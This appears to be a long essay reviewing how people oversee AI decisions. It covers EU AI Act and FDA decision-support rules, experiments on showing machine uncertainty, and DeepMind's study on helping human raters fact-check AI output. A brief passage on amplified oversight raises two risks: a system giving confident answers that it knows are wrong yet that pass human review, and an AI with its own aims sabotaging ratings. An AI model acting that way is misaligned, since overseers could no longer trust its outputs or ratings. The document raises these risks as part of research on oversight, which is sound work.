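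The "preparatory task" exemption is hard to reconcile with the argument about steering. If the software chooses which ten notes the doctor reads, it both prepares the decision and influences it. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) partly address this. Cuatrecasas reports that the Commission wants the exemptions read narrowly, and that they don't apply to part of a larger system if the system's joint outputs materially influence a decision about someone. A company therefore couldn't escape the rules by selling the search tool, the summariser and the risk score as three programs that work together. *High risk AI system guidance published* (2026) adds that the parts may still be treated separately if they are genuinely separable.

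A tool that estimates the patient's risk of a clot would be unlikely to qualify for the exemption in Article 6(3). The exemption never covers Annex III systems that profile people, and estimating a person's health risk is a form of profiling. Many diagnostic tools are also high-risk because they are medical devices, and Article 6(3) doesn't apply to systems classified on that basis. Software that only files old scans by date is more likely to qualify. Under Article 14, the hospital's doctors would have to be able to understand and reject the 8% estimate, but the article sets no minimum time for doing so.

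### The FDA's test for clinical decision support

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. Since 2016 the law has excluded decision-support software that meets all four of these criteria, which the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test instrument, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
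2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as symptoms, a single test result or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for the recommendations, so that she doesn't rely primarily on them.

Software that fails the test counts as a device and may need FDA clearance or approval before sale. The test therefore determines whether the FDA checks the product, on the assumption that a doctor who can review a recommendation herself is some substitute for that check.

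The FDA interprets the third criterion as excluding software that gives a specific output or directive, or that replaces the doctor's judgement. Its 2022 guidance treated software as a device if it gave a single answer instead of a list of options, according to FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*. This was awkward when only one option was clinically appropriate, as Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support CDS software guidance* (2026) explains. A developer could satisfy the rule by adding options that no doctor should choose, but this would give doctors little extra freedom.

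The January 2026 guidance allows more single answers without changing the FDA's reading of the law. Software with a single output still fails the third criterion, but if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software passes the other tests, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules. The guidance's examples include software that recommends a specific antibiotic and software that gives a single diagnosis when the alternatives are highly improbable. National Law Review notes that the guidance doesn't explain how the FDA will judge whether an option is the only appropriate one. The policy is less secure than a legal exemption because the FDA could change its enforcement priorities.

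The single-option policy covers some probabilities as well as recommendations. Faruq and Deoras (2026), who work at the FDA, give the example of software that predicts a patient's risk of future heart problems. Their presentation of the guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, classifies this software as failing the third criterion but having one clinically appropriate output. A risk figure given alone, such as "8%", may therefore need the same leniency as a recommendation such as "scan this patient".

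The fourth criterion is that the doctor can review the basis for a recommendation. To meet it, the FDA recommends that the software or its labelling state who it is for, what information it uses, how it was built and tested, and which patients the data came from. The software should also flag missing or unexpected data for each patient. In one example that fails the criterion, software trained on 100,000 cases suggests follow-up after a mammogram, but the doctor can't see which parts of the record it used, whether the training and test data were independent, or which factors mattered most.

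Too much detail can overload a doctor, so the FDA wants the most relevant information shown first and the rest available on request. This is sensible, but someone still has to decide what is most relevant, and that choice can steer her decision.

Software for urgent, critical decisions fails the fourth criterion because the doctor is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendations. The 2022 guidance put this restriction under the third criterion. Faruq and Deoras confirm that the FDA removed it from there but still considers time under the fourth. The version issued on 6 January still contained some of the old wording, according to National Law Review, and the FDA reissued the guidance on 29 January to correct it.

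Urgency affects whether software qualifies for leniency. Software that predicts future heart problems qualifies, but the same software is a device if it predicts an event in the next 24 hours. Software that recommends a care pathway for chronic back pain also qualifies, but not if the pain comes from a recent injury that may need immediate treatment.

The guidance has no example about clots in the lung, but its other examples suggest how it would treat different tools:

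| Tool | Likely status | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Looks for a clot on the CT image | Device | It analyses a medical image |
| Shows the emergency doctor "8%" or "scan advised" | Device | The decision is urgent |
| Gives the emergency doctor three diagnoses with evidence for each | Probably a device | The decision is still urgent |
| Estimates a clinic patient's risk of a clot over the next year | Probably qualifies for leniency | There is time to review a single output |
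| Matches a clinic patient's record to a published guideline | Probably not a device | The doctor can check the guideline herself |

The third row matters most for this view. A list of diagnoses with evidence satisfies the third criterion, but in an emergency the FDA would still doubt that the doctor could review it independently, because removing the verdict doesn't give her more time. However, the guidance doesn't define "time-critical" in minutes, and a doctor with a stable patient may have enough time to read a page of evidence.

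### Conditions that an organisation can meet on paper

The laws differ in purpose, but between them they give a person's final say five conditions. An organisation can formally meet each one without making any difference to the decision:

| Condition | Where it appears most clearly | How to meet it only on paper |
|---|---|---|
| Authority to change the outcome | California's rules, AI Act | The doctor may overrule the tool, but only after the patient has gone home |
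| Time to consider the case | FDA guidance | The policy says "take as long as needed", but the rota allows ten seconds |
| Competence to judge the output | California's rules, AI Act | Everyone completes a one-hour online course |
| Access to the basis | FDA guidance | A link opens a 60-page technical document |
| Freedom to disagree | AI Act | Agreeing takes one click, while overruling requires a written reason and a manager's approval |

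The last example is less obviously bad than the others. Green includes written reasons and a supervisor's approval for overruling the system among the measures worth testing, since they might prevent careless changes. But they also make it easier for a tired doctor to agree than to overrule. Requiring a short reason for every decision would treat agreeing and overruling equally, though it would take more time.

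How often people overrule a machine isn't a reliable test of whether their final say counts. Green reports that some official guidance treats decisions as solely automated if the reviewer agrees too often. But if a tool gives the right yes-or-no answer in 95 of 100 cases, a perfect reviewer would overrule it five times. If an inspector expected 20 changes, she would have to reverse 15 correct answers.

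Supporters of the fourth view can reply that these tricks are a reason to test the conditions. The hospital can time its doctors and check whether they understand the output and correct more errors than they introduce. Green would require such evidence before a system is adopted, and monitoring afterwards. This is more demanding than any of the legal tests above, and some hospitals would find that their doctors can't provide the oversight promised in their policies.

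Those hospitals would then have to choose between dropping the tool, hiring more doctors and admitting that the machine decides. Dropping it could lead to more mistakes if the machine is right more often than the doctors, as it was on the confident cases in the routing example. Green's scheme allows mainly automated decisions if the algorithm is trustworthy and the decision needs little discretion, which could include finding a clot on an image. Deciding whether to scan a particular woman needs more discretion, because she may mind the radiation more than her doctor assumes. For such decisions, Green would have a person decide without the algorithm unless research shows that it helps.

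## Whether people decide better when shown the machine's uncertainty

Showing a doctor how confident a tool is helps her patients only if she understands the figure, adjusts how much she relies on the tool, and makes better decisions as a result. When she is checking for blood clots, for example, better decisions would mean that more patients with clots get scans, or fewer patients without clots do.

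Studies often measure one outcome and draw conclusions about another. A doctor may understand the uncertainty figure and ignore it. She may also come to distrust every answer that carries a warning, and so reject correct answers along with wrong ones, leaving her patients no better off.

### Weather and buses

The most encouraging results come from research on weather forecasts, not AI. In *Uncertainty Forecasts Improve Weather-Related Decisions and Attenuate the Effects of Forecast Error*, Joslyn and LeClerc (2012) asked people to use forecasts of the overnight low temperature to decide whether to salt the roads. People made better decisions when the forecast included a numerical estimate of its uncertainty.

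Suppose a road manager is deciding whether to salt a road tonight. Salting costs £1,000 and leaving an icy road untreated costs £5,000, so salting is worthwhile whenever the chance of ice is above 1,000/5,000 = 20%. The forecast low is 1°C. If forecast errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1°C, the chance of ice is about 16% and she shouldn't salt. If the standard deviation is 3°C, the chance is about 37% and she should. The forecast is the same in both cases, so she can't choose well without the probability.

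LeClerc and Joslyn (2011), in *The Effects of the Use of Uncertainty Estimates on Weather-Related Decision-Making*, suggested two reasons to publish uncertainty estimates. People with different tolerances for risk can each apply their own threshold, and a forecast may seem less wrong if the actual temperature falls within the predicted range. The road experiment supports the second reason. Large forecast errors made participants trust the forecasts less and salt the roads less often, but the uncertainty estimates reduced the effect of the errors.

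These experiments tested whether people who had the estimates decided better than people who didn't, which is a lower standard than matching the best possible decision-maker. Grounds (2016), in *Communicating Weather Uncertainty*, also cautioned that some people may benefit more than others.

Researchers studying bus arrival predictions first tested whether people understood the uncertainty, and later tested their decisions. In *When(ish) is My Bus?*, Kay, Kola and colleagues (2016) designed the quantile dotplot, a chart that shows the possible arrival times as a small number of dots. With 20 dots, each represents a 5% chance, so a passenger who counts two dots before 8:06 knows there is a 10% chance of the bus coming before then. People's estimates of these probabilities varied less with dotplots than with smooth curves, by a factor of about 1.15.

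Fernandes, Walls and colleagues (2018), in *Uncertainty Displays Using Quantile Dotplots or CDFs Improve Transit Decision-Making*, paid people according to how well they chose when to catch a bus. Dotplots made their decisions better and more consistent than a display with no uncertainty. The standard deviation of the same person's results was 3 percentage points with dotplots, 4 points less than without uncertainty. A curve showing the chance that the bus has come by each minute did nearly as well. Both charts did better than text, and the results with text depended on which probability it gave. This is probably because a sentence such as "85% chance that the bus comes after 8:06" suits a passenger who will accept a 15% risk of missing the bus, but one who will accept only 5% has to guess how much earlier to leave.

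In both settings, people knew how bad each mistake would be for them, which the forecast didn't include. They only had to weigh a risk, not judge whether the machine was right.

Even with simple charts, good understanding doesn't guarantee good decisions. Kale, Kay and Hullman (2020) tested four ways of drawing uncertainty, each with and without a mark for the average. The mark slightly biased people's estimates and decisions, perhaps by drawing attention away from the uncertainty. The designs that produced the least biased estimates did not produce the best decisions. A designer who tests only whether people read a chart correctly may therefore choose the wrong one.

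In Rollwagen and colleagues' study, 16 hospital staff usually identified the days when the staffing plan needed changing, but often misread the uncertainty in the forecasts. The researchers scored answers from 0 to 1, deducting for missed days and wrong ones. When asked which days needed a change, participants scored 0.94 with shaded ranges around the forecasts and 0.96 without. The screen also marked those days, so participants could find them without reading the ranges. When asked on which days the forecast of care needs was least uncertain, they scored only 0.38, although a button on the screen opened an explanation of the shading. The ranges lowered participants' confidence in their decisions from 5.0 to 3.9 on a seven-point scale.

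### Lists that grow with the machine's doubt

An AI classifier's answer may be wrong, so the user has to decide whether to accept it as well as what to do about it. Cresswell and colleagues tested whether prediction sets, which are lists of possible answers whose length varies with the model's uncertainty, help with this. Their preregistered experiment had 450 participants and three tasks: naming everyday objects photographed from odd angles and shown for 0.22 seconds, identifying the emotion in online comments, and deciding what kind of thing a name in a sentence refers to. For each task, 50 people worked alone, 50 saw the model's three most likely answers, and 50 saw a prediction set. Both kinds of list contained the right answer about equally often, and neither gave probabilities or a ranking.

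| Task | Model's first answer right | Average length of prediction set | Gain over no help | Gain over lists of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 83% | 1.7 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Emotions | 67% | 2.5 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Names | 91% | 1.8 | 1.0 | 0.7 |

The gains are differences in average accuracy, measured in standard deviations. All six were statistically significant. On the emotions task, people were right 59.1% of the time with prediction sets and 55.4% with lists of three. There was no consistent effect on speed.

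The trial is good evidence that varying the length of the list helps, but it can't show whether a prediction set is better than a plain recommendation, because no group saw only the model's first answer. On emotions and names, that first answer was right more often than people were with either kind of list. The sets helped most when they contained a single answer, which amounts to a plain recommendation.

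Longer sets were less useful, partly because people working alone also did worse on cases where the model's uncertainty was high. People chose an answer from the set about as often as the researchers had told them it contained the right one, but they followed the fixed lists slightly too often.

### Probabilities for people who know the subject

Showing a machine's confidence should be most useful to people who know enough to recognise some of its mistakes. *Combining uncertainty information with AI recommendations supports calibration with domain knowledge* (Vasudevanallur Subramanian, Canfield and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 201 people and 32 pictures of plants and animals. Participants first chose one of six labels for each picture on their own, then chose again after seeing the labels ranked by the AI. About half of them also saw the probability of each label, with a coloured bar.

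| | Alone | With ranked labels | With ranked labels and probabilities | AI's first answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pictures | 36% | 52% | 57% | 59% |
| Plants | 27% | 46% | 53% | 58% |
| Animals | 48% | 59% | 63% | 62% |

(The "alone" column covers all participants.) The probabilities raised accuracy by five points overall. The effect was statistically significant for plants, which participants said they knew less about, but not for animals. This suggests that the probabilities helped mainly because they led people to follow the AI more often. Someone who always picked the AI's first answer would have scored 59%, slightly better than the average participant who saw the probabilities.

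The study's title refers to a different result, about confidence. When people weren't shown probabilities, those who thought they knew a lot about animals were more confident in their answers than those who didn't. When people were shown probabilities, this difference largely disappeared, because the first group became less confident and the second became more confident. Self-rated knowledge made no difference to how much the probabilities improved accuracy.

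The researchers conclude that stating uncertainty can reduce overconfidence. However, their measure of overconfidence is crude. They counted anyone who ticked "80–99% confident" as 80% confident, which may understate how overconfident people were. The participants also rated their own knowledge, and few were likely to be experts, so the study provides little evidence about how a radiologist would use the same figures.

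### Uncertainty by word, by step or for the whole answer

A language model's answer may contain ten claims, some much less certain than others. A single percentage for the whole answer doesn't show which claims are less certain, but marking the uncertainty of each part could. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested this approach with 192 people who had degrees but did not work in medicine. Each person answered eight difficult medical questions, and before answering each one they read an answer from GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model. Four of the model's answers were right and four were wrong. Participants could open the links in the model's answer or search the web before deciding.

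One group saw no uncertainty, and another saw a single uncertainty bar for the whole answer. A third saw a diagram of the main claim with the arguments for and against it, each with its own uncertainty value, which the researchers call relation-level uncertainty. The last group saw each word shaded red according to how low a probability the model had assigned it.

| Uncertainty shown | Agreed when AI was right | Agreed when AI was wrong | Final accuracy | Confidence in own answer (1–5) |
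|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 52% | 66% | 4.25 |
| Whole answer | 77% | 55% | 62% | 4.09 |
| Each argument | 82% | 52% | 65% | 3.96 |
| Each word | 89% | 57% | 65% | 4.16 |

None of the displays significantly improved accuracy. Shading the words made people agree with the AI more often, by about six points both when it was right and when it was wrong. With equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the two effects cancel out. Had the researchers measured only agreement, they might have correctly concluded that the shading made people trust the AI more, but they could not have told whether the added trust was justified.

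The diagram had a different effect, making people less confident in their own answers but also less likely to check. They opened a link on 32% of questions, down from 56%, and searched the web on 25%, down from 34%. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram was clear enough for people to judge the answer without outside help. But people who saw it were no more accurate, and they had replaced independent sources with figures from the model. Evidence-only support carries a similar risk, because a neat display of arguments on both sides can make people feel that they have already checked.

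It is not certain which feature mattered, because each display used a different method of estimating uncertainty and a different level of detail, and the diagram also rearranged the content of the answer. The researchers tested many outcomes, so a few of the differences could be due to chance. They chose the answers without regard to how well the stated uncertainty matched the errors, in order to reproduce current practice. They suspect that the model's overconfidence is one reason accuracy didn't improve.

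### Hedged language

In conversation, people usually express uncertainty with phrases such as "I think so" or "I'm not sure" rather than percentages, and a language model can do the same. In an experiment by Kim and colleagues (2024), answers that began "I'm not sure, but..." made people less likely to follow a model when it was wrong, while impersonal wording had less effect. *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) describes this as lowering acceptance without improving accuracy, but Kim and colleagues reported that the first-person wording improved accuracy.

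An experiment by Poelitz and colleagues helps explain how hedging can affect decisions in either direction. They used recordings of a puzzle game in which a person tells GPT-4.1 which of 24 similar pieces to place. The person can see the target pattern but not the pieces. The model often picked the wrong piece and described its move vaguely, for example by repeating the instruction. The researchers showed these exchanges to 210 people and asked whether they would accept each move. They changed the model's message for some groups and let one group see the board.

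| What participants saw | Accepted right moves | Accepted wrong moves | Judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original message | 79% | 78% | 43% |
| Message with a precise description of the piece | 79% | 57% | 56% |
| Description, with hedges on wrong moves only | 74% | 36% | 67% |
| Description, with hedges where the model was unsure | 60% | 50% | 54% |
| Original message and the board | 65% | 30% | 68% |

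The last column combines the first two, given that the model was right on 36.4% of the moves. A judgement counts as correct if the person accepted a right move or didn't accept a wrong one. With the original messages, people couldn't tell right moves from wrong ones at all.

The precise description, which showed no uncertainty, cut acceptance of wrong moves by 21 points without meaningfully reducing acceptance of right ones. It worked because participants knew which piece the instruction meant and could compare it with the piece the model had chosen.

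With hedges added to about half of the wrong moves, people performed nearly as well as those who could see the board. But the researchers placed these hedges using the answer key, which no working system has. In the more realistic version, the model estimated how likely each piece was to be the right one, and the researchers added a hedge when these probabilities were spread widely enough. People then did no better than with the description alone.

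The model hedged mostly on wrong moves (29 of 42, or 69%), but people reacted more strongly when it hedged on right ones. A hedge lowered acceptance of wrong moves by about 16 points, which prevents about 4.6 mistakes over 29 moves. It lowered acceptance of right moves by about 37 points, which leads people to reject about 4.8 correct answers over 13 moves. The hedges therefore prevented about as many mistakes as they caused. The exact balance is uncertain because there were few moves and the drop on the wrong ones wasn't statistically significant.

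Two features of the experiment limit what it shows about hedging in general. Participants judged recordings and never faced the consequences of their choices. The model was also wrong so often that someone who refused every move would have judged 64% correctly, only three percentage points fewer than people who saw the perfectly placed hedges. Most tools in use are right far more often, which makes good hedging harder.

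### When a warning is worth heeding

Suppose a tool answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 95 right. It adds a warning to four of the five wrong answers and to ten of the right ones. The warnings cover 80% of the errors, but only 4 of the 14 warnings, or 29%, are on wrong answers. If the user reverses every answer that has a warning, she corrects four errors and introduces ten.

Whether the doctor should heed a warning that is correct 29% of the time depends on her decision threshold. If ignoring a correct warning is as bad as heeding a false one, she should ignore the warnings, because fewer than half are correct. But if the tool has answered "no clot" and she would order a scan for any chance of a clot above 5%, she should order it, because there is a 29% chance that the tool is wrong.

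Most experiments with AI score every error equally. In such a test, knowing the machine's confidence can improve a person's score only if she has another source of information, such as her training, a textbook or a look at the patient. Without one, she should give the machine's most likely answer whether its confidence is 55% or 95%.

As with routing, a warning then helps only if the user does better than the machine on the marked answers. The machine is right on ten of the 14, or 71%, so a user who would get only 60% of them right alone should ignore the warnings. Poelitz and colleagues describe a similar problem in Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020). Participants sensibly accepted more of the AI's high-confidence recommendations than its low-confidence ones, but their decisions didn't improve, because the cases that were hard for the AI were also hard for them.

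Stated uncertainty should therefore help when it separates right answers from wrong ones and the person has information the machine lacks, either about the case or about the consequences of each mistake. The successful experiments fit this description. People in the weather and bus studies could weigh the consequences of each mistake, and participants in the puzzle study knew which piece the instruction meant. If the cases that are hard for the machine are also hard for the person, or if warnings appear on right and wrong answers alike, people may change how much they rely on the machine without deciding any better, or may decide worse. A mixture of such cases would also explain why Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 review found no significant benefit from showing an AI's confidence.

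### When the stated confidence is wrong

Overconfidence does the most damage close to a decision threshold. Suppose a tool reports "no clot, 99%" for 100 patients, but only 93 of them are free of clots. A doctor who scans patients when their risk is above 5% treats a missed clot as 19 times as harmful as an unnecessary scan. She reads the risk as 1% and sends all 100 home, missing 7 clots and causing 7 × 19 = 133 units of harm. She would have scanned them all if the tool had shown the true risk of 7%, and the 93 unnecessary scans would have caused 93 units of harm. If the tool is underconfident, she instead scans patients who should have gone home.

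Recalibration corrects average confidence but doesn't show which answers are wrong. In a larger set of puzzle moves, 53% were right, and temperature scaling lowered GPT-4.1's average confidence from 97% to 53%. But the AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, was 0.64 before scaling and 0.62 after, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

A model's reported uncertainty can also rise with one source of error and barely respond to another. Poelitz and colleagues varied how vague the instructions were and how many similar pieces were on the board. Vague instructions raised both the models' errors and their reported uncertainty. Similar pieces raised the error rate from 19% to 50%, but the reported uncertainty hardly changed. A model often settled on the wrong piece with almost as much confidence as it had had in the right one, instead of dividing its belief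 among the similar pieces.

Similarly, a diagnostic tool might report low confidence when the notes are thin but high confidence when two diseases look alike. A doctor who had learned to trust its confidence on the first kind of case would then have no warning that it might be wrong on the second.

People can learn to discount an overconfident machine if they find out how often it is right. Poelitz and colleagues cite an experiment by Rechkemmer and Yin (2022) in which a model's stated confidence affected what people believed about its answers, but the accuracy they observed had a stronger effect on whether they accepted those answers. The road manager gets this feedback every morning, when she can see whether the roads froze. A doctor who sends a patient home may never hear whether there was a clot, so she has little chance to correct the machine's figure from experience.

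## Whether a verdict helps or misleads the person who must decide

Most experiments on stated uncertainty show the machine's answer and vary what appears beside it. Advocates of evidence-only support would remove the answer. Researchers at Google DeepMind tested that idea on a large scale by asking people to fact-check AI-written text.

### Why people check AI output

AI companies pay people to rate their models' answers, then use the ratings to train and test the models. If the raters approve answers that look good but are wrong, training produces more of them. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, studied how AI could help raters avoid this mistake.

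Their work belongs to a field called amplified oversight, which uses AI to help people supervise AI. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) explain why Google DeepMind thinks people will need this help. They see no fundamental reason why AI should stop at human ability, and they expect supervision to become harder as AI moves further beyond it. One danger they describe is a system that gives confident answers that stand up to human scrutiny, even though the system in some sense knows they are wrong.

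AI could also do all the rating. Jain and colleagues want to keep people involved because AI systems may have weaknesses that people don't share, because human values change, and because an AI system with aims of its own might sabotage the ratings. These are good reasons for people to check the ratings, but they don't show that people make the ratings more accurate.

### The sentences and the AI rater

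The researchers collected 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot, then called Bard, gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. A typical sentence would be "These elements act as fertilizers for algae," from an answer about why some lakes are green. Three trained fact-checkers judged each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and their majority verdict counted as the correct answer.

The AI rater was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model from 2024, which the researchers trained on examples of fact-checking by people. It worked in five steps:

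1. Split the sentence into separate factual claims.
2. Search the web for pages that support or contradict each claim.
3. Select the most relevant quotations, word for word, with links.
4. Explain what the quotations show about each claim, and rate the claim.
5. Rate the whole sentence accurate or inaccurate.

The researchers ran the AI rater 50 times on each sentence and discarded the runs that were in the wrong format, which left about 33 on average. They took the most common rating from these runs and used the share of runs that agreed with it as the AI's confidence. If 20 of 33 runs rated a sentence accurate, for example, the confidence was 61%. These confidence figures were fairly well calibrated.

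### Sending the doubtful sentences to people

To test how well people did alone, the researchers recruited 475 participants through Prolific, a website for paid research studies. Participants could search the web but saw none of the AI's work. Individual raters were right 75.1% of the time. A majority vote among the people who rated each sentence, between five and six on average, was right 80.6% of the time (an appendix gives 84.7%). The AI did better than both, at 87.7%.

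But the AI did worse than people on the sentences it was least sure about. On the 280 sentences with a confidence of 62% or less, it was right 60.5% of the time and the majority vote 71.3%. Routing those sentences to people therefore raised accuracy overall:

| | Right on the 1,638 other sentences | Right on the 280 doubtful ones | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI rates everything | 1,513 | 169 | 87.7% |
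| People rate the doubtful ones without help | 1,513 | 200 | 89.3% |
| People rate the doubtful ones with evidence from the AI | 1,513 | 237 | 91.3% |

(The counts follow from the published percentages and are approximate.)

Both improvements were statistically significant. The first is slightly overstated because the researchers chose the 62% cut-off after seeing which cut-offs worked best on the same sentences. They acknowledge this, and other cut-offs below 74% also gave better results than the AI alone.

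People helped here because both conditions for routing held: the AI's confidence was a good guide to where it would fail, and people's accuracy fell less than the AI's on the sentences that were difficult for the AI.

### Ten groups and nine displays

The evidence in the last row of the table was one of nine kinds of help Jain and colleagues tried. They divided a new round of raters into ten groups of about 72 people. One group worked without help. Another saw the AI's web searches and their results, and a third also saw the quotations the AI had selected, which the researchers call evidence. Six groups saw various combinations of the AI's reasoning, verdicts and confidence. The last group saw a "debate" of two complete write-ups, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was inaccurate. Every display carried a warning that it could be misleading.

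These are some of the results for individual raters on the 280 doubtful sentences:

| What raters saw | Right overall | Right when the AI's verdict was right | Right when the AI's verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | No significant change | No significant change |
| Search results and evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | About 45% |
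| Debate | 64.9% | No significant change | No significant change |

(The 45% follows from the other figures in its row.)

Evidence made raters more accurate when the AI was right but did not significantly change their accuracy when it was wrong. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdicts raised accuracy even more when the AI was right, by about 15 points, but lowered it by about 16 points when the AI was wrong, so the two effects nearly cancelled out.

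Showing people only the evidence may do no harm when the AI's verdict is wrong, because if the AI found the right web page but misread it, a person can still read the quotation correctly. The AI's choice of quotations also seems to matter. People who saw the raw search results had access to much of the same material and spent the longest on each sentence, but they were no more accurate than people without help. So the AI still shaped decisions in the evidence group by choosing what the raters read.

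Showing people that the AI had low confidence did not protect them from its wrong verdicts. The AI's confidence was low in all 280 verdicts, yet raters who saw only a verdict and its confidence did significantly worse than unassisted raters when the AI was wrong. In a further test, wrong verdicts with reasoning still misled people even though the researchers offered to double their hourly pay if they got at least 80% right.

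The harm from wrong verdicts with reasoning is very unlikely to be chance (*p* < 0.001), but the overall benefit of showing evidence is less certain. Its *p* value against no help was 0.023, but the researchers compared nine displays with no help, and a strict correction for nine comparisons would require a value below about 0.006. Evidence also significantly outperformed only two of the other eight displays, the debate and the verdict with confidence.

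### Raters with more practice

Practice could also explain some of the two-point gain over unassisted routing, as Jain and colleagues accept. The 91.3% result came from an extra round in which earlier participants could return, while the unassisted ratings came from the first round.

A later wave allows a fairer comparison, because people with and without help took part at the same time. By then, unassisted raters were right on 82.7% of all the sentences, up from 75.1% in the first round. The researchers again sent the 280 doubtful sentences to people and took majority votes:

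| Help for the people rating the doubtful sentences | Right on all 1,918 sentences |
|---|---|
| None | 90.3% |
| Search results and evidence | 90.5% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 89.3% |
| Evidence, reasoning, verdicts and confidence | 88.9% |

The advantage of evidence had shrunk from 2 points to 0.2. On the doubtful sentences, the fullest display now lowered individual accuracy from 74.1% to 70.0%, a statistically significant drop.

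The researchers conclude that people need different kinds of help as they improve. This is plausible, but they compared different groups rather than following the same individuals, so the later raters may have been better partly because they started out better. In either case, help that suits beginners can hold back people who are good at the task. A hospital that tests a display on trainees can't assume it will also help consultants.

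Routing held up better than evidence did. Sending the doubtful sentences to unassisted people beat the AI alone in both waves.

### How often the machine is wrong

A verdict helps when it is right and harms when it is wrong, so its value depends on how often each happens. The figures from the ten-group experiment give a rough idea of where the balance lies. If the AI is right on a fraction *p* of the sentences, raters who see evidence will get 79.3*p* + 64(1 − *p*) percent right, and raters who also see reasoning and verdicts will get 86*p* + 45(1 − *p*) percent right. The two are equal when

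*p* = (64 − 45)/(64 − 45 + 86 − 79.3) = 19/25.7, or about 74%.

On the doubtful sentences, the AI was right only 60.5% of the time, so showing people evidence worked better than showing them its verdict. The verdict would be better if the AI were right more than 74% of the time. But above about 76%, the AI alone would do better than people who see its verdicts. Those people are right 86% of the time when the AI is right and 45% when it is wrong, so an AI that is right with probability *p* beats them when 100*p* > 86*p* + 45(1 − *p*), or *p* > 45/59.

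If a hospital were free to let the machine decide, showing a doctor the verdict would therefore be the best option only when the machine is right between 74% and 76% of the time. If the law or the patient requires a doctor to decide, she should see the verdict whenever the machine is right more than about 74% of the time. The exact figures won't carry over to other tasks. The calculation also depends on raters doing equally well on sentences that are easier for the AI, which is unlikely.

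Jain and colleagues looked for a gain from using different displays at different levels of AI confidence. On sentences where the AI was more confident, some displays did better than showing evidence, but mixing displays did not improve the overall result. They think this is because the AI alone did even better on those sentences.

An experiment on house prices shows a similar trade-off. Le and colleagues asked 302 people on Prolific to judge whether each of 12 houses in Ames, Iowa, had sold for a low, medium or high price. Everyone saw six facts about each house, such as its age and location. One group also saw a model's prediction and how strongly each fact counted for or against it. A second group saw the same evidence but not the prediction it referred to. The third group, which used the evaluative AI version, saw evidence for and against all three prices but no prediction.

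| | Prediction with its evidence | Evidence for a hidden prediction | Evidence for all three prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the model when it was wrong | 74% | 54% | 53% |
| Disagreed with the model when it was right | 18% | 41% | 24% |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.290 | 0.295 | 0.267 |
| Average time for the task | 17.9 minutes | 18.6 minutes | 18.1 minutes |

People who saw evidence for all three prices had the best Brier scores, which means their stated likelihoods were closest to the truth. They took no longer than the others. Showing only the evidence for a prediction, without the prediction itself, worked badly because people couldn't tell what the evidence was for and often ignored it.

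However, this result depends on the choice of houses. The researchers picked 12 houses so that the model was wrong on six of them. Compared with the group that saw predictions, people with evidence for every price were 21 percentage points less likely to choose the model's price when it was wrong, but also 7 points less likely to choose it when it was right. Showing the prediction would therefore have produced more correct answers if the model had been right more than about 76% of the time. That figure assumes that everyone who rejected the model's wrong price chose the right one. If some chose another wrong price, the threshold is lower.

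Le and colleagues call agreement with a wrong prediction over-reliance. But some participants who agreed might have made the same mistake without help, and the study had no unassisted group to show how many.

### People who know less than the machine

A verdict is most useful to someone who would otherwise do badly. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 27 master's students visual puzzles in which they chose the panel that completed a pattern. The students first answered alone, then saw an AI's answer, and then an explanation, either in words or as a map of the parts of the image that most influenced the AI. They could change their answer after seeing the AI's answer and again after seeing the explanation.

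| | Right | Average confidence (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

The AI's answer produced all of the improvement. The explanation made students more confident but no more accurate. Even with the AI's answer, they were right much less than 76% of the time, the accuracy the researchers had told them to expect from the AI.

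One reason is that students who felt sure of their own answer were reluctant to change it. When the AI disagreed with them, 82% of those with the lowest confidence adopted its answer, compared with 36% of those with the highest. Keeping their own answer makes sense for people with good reason to be confident, but these puzzles were hard for nearly everyone.

In a second experiment, 100 students worked on ten harder puzzles, six of which the AI answered correctly. Students without help got 24.6% right. Four other groups saw the AI's answer, either alone or with an explanation, an image map or probabilities, and did much better, getting between 53.5% and 60.5% right. The differences between these four groups were not statistically significant, and none of them clearly beat the AI's own 60%.

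People can do better than the machine only if they have knowledge it lacks. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, make this point about an influential 2022 experiment in which people who could talk to a language model did better than the model alone or people without it. They reanalysed the data and found that, on questions of factual knowledge, people who had longer conversations with the model were less likely to be right. Many of the successful participants may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest. As models learn more, people will have less knowledge that the models lack, so this strategy will become less useful.

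In the fact-checking study, too, people could improve on the AI's ratings of the 280 doubtful sentences because they were already better than the AI at rating them. Less experienced raters could use evidence in their own reasoning, whereas a verdict gave them the conclusion of a system that was worse at the task than people were.

### Whether the reasons can be checked

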